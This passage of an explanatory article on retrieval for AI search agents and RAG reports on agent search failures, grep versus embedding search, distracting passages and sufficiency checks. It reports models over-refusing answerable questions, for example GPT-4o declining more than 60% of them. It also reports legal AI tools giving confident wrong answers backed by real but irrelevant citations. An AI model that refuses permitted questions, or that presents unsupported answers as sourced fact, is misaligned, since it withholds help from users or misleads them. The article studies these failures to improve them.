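
Zhao and colleagues also examined 175 runs in which GPT-5-mini searched with their retriever, RTriever-4B. They describe five recurring patterns, one of which is a success. When asked why the Antarctic ice sheet is only a few kilometres thick, the agent found ten gold passages in its first two searches, stopped after the third and covered every part of the answer.

The worst failure was on a question from a user who couldn't find the Apply Force Torque plugin in Gazebo Garden, a version of a robot simulator. The user only has to select it from the "Plugins" menu in the toolbar, and two gold passages explain this. The agent searched 13 times and found neither. Its queries included "ApplyForceTorque plugin gazebo garden", "Gazebo Garden plugins list documentation" and "Gazebo Classic vs Garden plugins compatibility".

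The retriever kept returning passages about similar things: a tutorial for the older Gazebo Classic, a component that applies force to joints, and another that applies force from program code. GPT-5-mini concluded from these that the plugin "is simply not part of Garden" and recommended the programming components as substitutes. The answer covered none of the required parts and received the lowest grade.

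The retriever caused much of the failure, since the query about the plugins list nearly describes one of the gold passages. But none of the queries that Zhao and colleagues list mentions a menu, a toolbar or a button. The agent seems to have assumed early on that the problem was missing software, and each batch of results made that assumption look more plausible.

In the third pattern, the retriever keeps returning the same passages. For a question about whether animals or plants from different biological families have ever produced offspring together, 12 searches returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. A passage on the closest relatives of primates appeared seven times, and passages on human monogamy also recurred, even though the agent kept rewording its queries. New queries don't help much if the retriever places them all near the same passages.

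Sometimes the agent keeps searching for only one part of a question. A user with a file of climate records asked what the value 317 meant in a column called EMXT, and where to get monthly data in bulk. All seven searches were about the column and its units. The agent explained that EMXT is the month's highest temperature, but a better retriever could not have helped it answer the second part, because it never searched for the datasets.

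The last pattern is failing to stop searching. Someone wanted a name for the feeling of being repeatedly interrupted in the same way. The agent had found the frequency illusion, also known as the Baader–Meinhof phenomenon, by its second search. It then tried the spotlight effect, the illusion of control, Jung's synchronicity and the clustering illusion. The answer was still good, but it read like a survey of biases, and four of the six searches added little.

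### Questions that take twenty searches

Agents usually need only a handful of searches to answer BRIGHT's questions. The questions in OpenAI's *BrowseComp* benchmark are far harder. They describe a person or thing through several obscure clues and ask for its name or a fact about it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of these questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so researchers can change the retriever while keeping everything else the same.

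The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Model | With BM25 | With the Qwen3 embedding model (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% (23.2) | 70.1% (21.7) |
| o3 | 49.3% (25.9) | 63.5% (24.0) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% (11.2) | 36.1% (10.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% (10.4) | 35.4% (8.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% (0.9) | 10.4% (0.9) |

Repeated searching helps BM25 find far more of the necessary documents. With the full question as its query, BM25 finds 4.7% of them in its first 100 results. GPT-5's 23 BM25 searches per question returned at most about 116 results, which contained 61.7% of the necessary documents. The number of results is nearly the same, so almost all of the improvement comes from better queries.

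Even so, GPT-5's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with BM25 than with the embedding model, and more searching did not close such gaps. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b has settings for how long it reasons. At the highest setting with BM25, it made 27 searches and answered 21.1% of questions correctly. At the medium setting with the Qwen3 embedding model, it made half as many searches and answered 29.9% correctly.

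Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the necessary documents directly, and it answered 93.5% of the questions, so nearly all of its difficulty was in finding the evidence. These models are from 2025, and newer ones search much better, but the benchmark shows that a model able to answer questions from the right documents can still fail because its searches don't find them.

### Giving the retriever the agent's reasoning

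An agent's query often makes sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already found. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, the agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary embedding model returned pages about video game studios. Just before the search, the agent had written much more clearly that it was looking for a Grammy-winning musician who had made a track, probably progressive house, in the back room of a small studio.

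*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by the same team, trains a retriever that embeds this reasoning together with the query. The agent writes the reasoning anyway, so it doesn't have to generate any extra text. To make training data, the researchers ran an agent on questions with known answers. At each search, a language model given the answer ranked the candidate documents. The top one became the gold document and the bottom seven became negatives. About 5,200 such examples were enough to retrain the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model.

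The results below are for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-weight agent from Alibaba.

| Retriever | Correct answers | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% | 32.9 |
| Qwen3 embedding model (4B) | 48.7% | 31.0 |
| The same, with the reasoning added | 55.5% | 29.2 |
| The same, trained on agent queries alone | 59.4% | 28.0 |
| AgentIR-4B (both) | 66.3% | 25.9 |

Both changes help, and their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. Without the training, though, adding the reasoning raised the score of another agent, GLM-4.7, only from 50.5% to 50.9%.

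ReasonEmbed-8B with its own query-rewriting model reached only 31.1%, below BM25, because the rewriter received the query without its history. The rewritten query treated "backroom studio" as a company name and added a made-up location in Los Angeles.

However, adding the reasoning from all earlier searches lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 63.1%. The latest reasoning already repeats over 40% of the clues gathered so far, and it usually leaves out guesses that the agent has dropped. Earlier in the same run, the agent had considered the composer Jesper Kyd. Once it had found the right musician, Otto Knows, including Kyd's name could only misdirect the search.

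### Do agents need embeddings at all?

Many programming agents search files without embeddings, using commands such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given string or pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on BrowseComp-Plus in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, which shares its main title with the NVIDIA paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions with the Qwen3 embedding model as its search tool and 80.0% with only a command line. The whole test cost $1,440 with the embedding model and $1,016 with the command line.

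In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano, the agent with the command line answered more questions correctly than the agent with embeddings (73 of 100 versus 45), even though it came across fewer of the gold documents (28.0% versus 56.7%). Li and colleagues explain that an agent with grep can combine conditions, jump to the exact line and check the text around it.

Some of that advantage comes from reading more of each document rather than from searching. The standard BrowseComp-Plus search tool returns only the first 512 tokens of each document, and the documents average over 5,000 words. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy with embeddings rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. A fair test would let both agents read documents in the same way.

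Grep also works less well as the collection grows. In a large collection, a common word matches thousands of lines, and the agent may never reach the useful one. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the number of commands per question rose from 39 to 87. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%.

*A New Role for Relevance* combines embedding search with command-line search. Its agent uses an embedding model to rank the documents and then runs grep through them in that order, so lines from promising documents appear first. With GPT-5.4-mini on 100 questions, the strongest version answered 84% correctly and made 24 tool calls, compared with 78% and 99 calls for an agent using the command line alone. An agent with only embedding search answered 55% correctly. When the collection was expanded to a million documents, the combined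 agent still answered 79% correctly.

Keyword search with BM25 can also beat embeddings inside an agent. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the research agent DR Tulu on searches for scientific papers. On questions with a single correct paper, the agent found it 81.2% of the time with BM25, 63.0% with a GTE-Qwen embedding model and 49.3% with ReasonIR. DR Tulu tends to write strings of keywords, which suit BM25 but are unlike the long questions ReasonIR was trained on. On open-ended questions about related work, where exact terms matter less, the GTE-Qwen model scored slightly higher than BM25, 33.0 to 30.7.

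*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether grep or embedding search does better can depend on how the results reach the model. The researchers asked 116 questions about long past conversations, using ten combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep won in all ten. When the software saved the results to a file that the model had to open, embeddings won in five. That change alone cut the grep score of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%. In the researchers' own software, each grep run began with 15 results from an embedding search, so those runs didn't test grep alone.

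Embeddings are most useful when the agent doesn't know which words to look for. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains an agent to search by command line, acknowledges that embeddings can handle differences in wording better. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models found the right files in a code base more accurately with embedding-based search than with grep, because with grep they had to guess the names the programmers had chosen. After training, about two embedding searches were enough. Messy text is also a problem for grep. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that errors from converting a PDF to text seriously weakened exact matching in a long financial document.

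There is less evidence for reasoning tasks. On four of BRIGHT's forum sets, Li and colleagues' command-line agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 62.4, compared with 44.4 for the reranker ReasonRank-32B. But Claude is a far stronger model, and it may have learned some of these threads in training. The forum sets also suit grep, since a model that can explain why logs sprout can search for "meristem". In the mathematics problem about Hamlet's people and animals, the useful passage is about postage stamps and needn't name the theorem, so the agent would have to guess that stamps were involved. Neither Li and colleagues nor *A New Role for Relevance* tested the mathematics sets.

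The language model may matter more than the search tool. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gave a programming agent 96 tasks and compared grep, a keyword index, an embedding index and a system that chose between them. The share of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points across the four. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the language model and its set-up. For single searches, BM25 beat embeddings on about a quarter of the queries, but none of the classifiers or language models tested could predict from the query which ones.

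## What do retrieval failures do to the reliability of answers?

Similarity search always returns the k closest passages, even if the answer isn't in the collection. As Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, it has no equivalent of the miss that a web cache reports when it doesn't hold a requested page. The passages it returns are usually on topic, and an answer based on them can cite real documents, so the user gets no warning. This is how the wrong answer about the Gazebo plugin came about.

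A passage can have a high similarity score without containing the answer, because the score only measures how similar the passage is to the question. Suppose someone asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage states that Bong Joon-ho directed the film, and another states that it won an award in 2019. Both would probably score well, but neither contains his birth year.

Chen and colleagues tested how well word overlap predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, word overlap ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage, the figure fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A relevance score from a small language model averaged 72.1% across six datasets.

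### A wrong passage next to the right one

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an unhelpful passage tempts a model to answer. They gave the model one such passage p with a question q and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(model declines | q, p)

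A further experiment combined gold passages from Natural Questions with either a weakly distracting passage (scored below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8). Strongly distracting passages lowered the accuracy of all seven models by about 6 to 11 percentage points, even though the gold passage still contained the answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, and Llama 3.2 3B from 82.6% to 71.5%.

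One example question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage calls it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but a small Falcon model gave that film as its answer.

Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write several kinds of unhelpful passages. Those that only discussed a related subject distracted least, while those that offered a wrong answer distracted more, even when the answer was described as false or uncertain. Among retrieved passages, the unhelpful ones ranked near the top distracted most, and adding a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. The mistakes that a better retriever still makes are more convincing, but it is usually worth using because it finds the right passage more often.

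Extra text could also hurt simply by making the input longer. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number and length of passages fixed and replaced the strongest competing passages with weaker ones. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, both small, older models. Competition therefore accounts for part of the damage.

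### Do stronger models resist distraction?

Recent models lose little accuracy when documents without the answer are added, as long as the right document is present. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents such as reports and papers. It added either real documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer or unrelated documents of similar length. The table shows the share of correct answers.

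| Model | Right document alone | With 4 similar documents | With 4 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

Gemini's score barely changes, and the other two models lose about six points with similar documents. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points may be noise. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) also reports that distracting passages do little harm if at least one relevant document is present.

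Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report much larger losses. They had a language model write a distractor for each question in 11 datasets and removed any that could help answer it. With these distractors added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 84.4 to 69.8 on the science exam GPQA, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored lower without distractors, lost a slightly smaller share of its average (35% against 38%), so the stronger model was not more resistant.

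These losses are a poor estimate of what an ordinary retriever would cause, because the distractors were written to mislead models on each question. The averages are also harmonic means, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. Still, the experiment covers reasoning tasks, which most distraction studies leave out, and it suggests that longer reasoning does not fix the problem. Accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens, although a confusing problem could cause both the long reasoning and the error. Letting the models use tools and work in several steps raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones, apparently because a wrong idea from one step carried over into the next.

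The number of distractors matters too. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), agents had to find a bottleneck hidden among plausible but irrelevant documents. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with 50 distractors. With 100, GPT-5 scored 37.7, Opus 29.3 and Sonnet 25.6.

### When none of the passages is enough

Most distraction experiments include the right passage. A retriever that misses a link that has to be inferred leaves the model with only wrong passages, which is a harder test. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguish these two situations. They call passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be inferred from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

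This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a language model can apply it to any question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues used it to sort questions from three datasets, then counted how often models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

Models declined to answer less often once they had passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Retrieval is meant to cause some of this drop, since the passages often contained the answer. But all the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and such passages can be worse than none. In one comparison from the study, which Chen and colleagues cite, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Even with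 sufficient passages, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

### Real cases, wrong law

Lawyers already pay for tools that fail in this way. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before testing. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete.

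| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | March–April | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | May | 42% | 25% | 33% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the retrieval-based tools, so retrieval helped. But the remaining errors were hard to spot because the citations usually led to real cases. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the plaintiff's name and the repeated word "judge" made the case appear similar to the question.

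In another answer, Lexis+ AI described the rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. Both decisions deal with the same kind of vehicle search, so similarity to the question can't determine which is still valid. A lawyer who clicks the citation finds a real decision on the right subject and has to read it to discover the mistake.

Some retrievals failed because finding the right documents required an inference that similarity ranking misses. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence, which the tool would have had to work out before searching.

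Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find likely causes of the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. As shares of all questions, these figures are similar, at about 8%, 6% and 7%. Westlaw's higher error rate comes mainly from reasoning errors, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers, often when the documents seemed relevant.

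Retrieval could account for a larger share of the hallucinations. Between 23% and 38% of hallucinated answers involved an authority that did not apply, such as one from the wrong jurisdiction or one that a higher court had overruled. (The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added.) The retriever may have failed to find the right authority, or the language model may have ignored it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the tools list the retrieved documents but not the excerpts that the model received.

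LexisNexis released a second version after the tests and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company seems to promise only that the links lead to real documents, and the answer about Judge Wilgarten meets that standard. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it after the first results came out.

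The error rates come from testing spring 2024 products on deliberately difficult questions, so they don't measure how often today's tools mislead lawyers in ordinary use. A stronger language model should reduce Westlaw's reasoning errors, but it would help less when the retriever doesn't supply the controlling case.

### Checking the passages before answering

One safeguard is to check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model writes an answer. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a small scorer that combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together classifies them as sufficient. The third signal matters because, as *SURE-RAG* (2026) argues, sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages. One passage can look convincing even when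 the set lacks a necessary link.

RINSE scored the sufficient set higher than the insufficient one in 83.7% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4%, though it could only answer yes or no, and ties counted as half. In practice, a system has to decide about one set at a time, which is harder. When RINSE decided whether 12 language models should answer, they answered 51.1% of the insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of the sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. The check thus stopped about a fifth of the unsupported answers, but also about a tenth of the supported ones.

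Other checks are stricter. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), which decides whether an agent should keep searching, accepted only 6.44% of insufficient evidence sets but rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. A rejection does less harm there because the agent can search again.

A failed search can be a useful signal. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the gold passages from its collections and compared an agent that searched with keywords and explicit logic to one that also used embeddings. The keyword agent declined to answer more often (82.8% against 76.7%) and gave fewer unsupported answers (8.3% against 12.8%), because repeated empty results suggested that the evidence was missing. This signal is less reliable for reasoning tasks, because a search for "sprouting logs" may find nothing useful even when the passage on the meristem is in the collection.

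Sufficiency checks also can't detect when a clear, complete passage is wrong. Joren and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that allows for this, so an overruled court decision can count as sufficient if the retrieved text doesn't mention the later ruling.

We also learn little from the tests about passages that supply a method. Mary's cookie puzzle already contains every number the solver needs, and the geometry solution that would help doesn't mention cookies. A checker that looks for each part of the question in the passages would probably reject that solution.

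### Telling the model to decline

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues gave this instruction to the same 12 models. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, and refused up to 29.7% of those whose passages were sufficient. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient passages, compared with 40.7% for Qwen3-14B.

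*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) tested larger models on questions that the leading ones could answer, after altering the questions or their passages so that no reliable answer was possible. With a single passage, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude fell to 36.1%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning did better. The models declined more often than these scores suggest, because declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure.

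Models can also be too cautious. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined 25.9% of the time and GPT-5 only 6.5%. But Claude was better than GPT-5 at declining when it should, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't make a model better.

How well an instruction to abstain works depends on what is wrong with the passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models when all five passages were on topic but lacked the answer, and when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the correct one. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the instruction worked well in the first case and failed in the second. This is to be expected, because nothing in an altered passage reveals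 the change, so only a model that had already learned the answer could detect the error.

Refusing to answer at all is also the wrong response to many questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies questions whose passages cover only some parts, so a good system would answer those parts and decline the rest. *CLADE* (2026) addresses cases where the passages can narrow down an answer without settling it.

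### Falling back on what the model knows

A model that declined to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Often the models had learned the answer in training, or the passages supplied one missing piece of it. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions.

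Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct, and had the model decline to answer only if the two together predicted an error. Among the answers the model gave, the share that were correct was 2 to 10% higher than when they used the model's estimate alone, though there was no difference for one model on MuSiQue.

Irrelevant passages can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asked questions about public companies, first without passages and then with irrelevant ones. In one group of questions, the irrelevant passages turned about half of GPT-5's correct answers into wrong ones. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that, for models with fewer than seven billion parameters, even gold passages, which contain the answer,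 did about as much harm as noisy ones on questions the model could already answer.

Training can reduce the damage from retrieval failures. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions accompanied by strongly distracting passages. When no passage contained the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. But when the right passage was present, it did slightly worse than the model trained on ordinary search results (59.8% against 62.4%).

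Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for identifying helpful text as it reasoned, as well as for answering correctly. With misleading distractors present, this raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding an instruction to the prompt raised it to only 25.0.

None of this helps when the model has no relevant knowledge, which is the usual reason for adding retrieval. Chen and colleagues included questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised. On these questions, four methods that judged the answer, for example by the model's confidence, told sufficient passages from insufficient ones 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, no better than chance.

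### Scoring passages by the answers they produce

The safeguards described so far act on one question at a time. Developers can also choose a retriever by measuring whether its passages lead to correct answers, since relevance labels can mislead them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes settings in which the gold passage reached the model more often but the model's answers got worse, probably because more unhelpful text came with it.

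*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) proposes eRAG, in which the language model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone. The quality of each answer becomes the passage's label, and the developer computes an ordinary ranking measure, such as precision, from the labels. If only the second and fifth of five passages lead to a correct answer, the labels are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and the precision is 0.4.

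The method was tested by comparing its scores with how well the model answered when it had all 50 retrieved passages. Kendall's tau measures how well the two agree. It is 1 if they put all cases in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the best result for each kind of label, with BM25 as the retriever.

| How passages get their labels | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
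| Another language model judges relevance | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Human annotators mark source articles | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The passage contains the correct answer | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the human labels. Annotators had marked whole Wikipedia articles, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage in a marked article as relevant, even though many have nothing to do with the question. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with 60 million parameters. A strong model that already knows the answer would get it right with any passage, so every passage would look useful. Subtracting the score the model gets without any passages would correct for this.

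eRAG is useful for reasoning tasks because it can credit a passage that looks nothing like the question. If the geometry solution leads a model to solve the cookie puzzle and Yanna's baking problem doesn't, the geometry solution gets the higher label. But a passage may also get credit when the model just guesses correctly. Because the model reads each passage alone, two passages that help only in combination both get low labels, and eRAG can't measure how much a passage distracts from a better one. It also requires questions with known answers, so a company can use it to compare retrievers on past cases but not to catch a bad answer to a new question.
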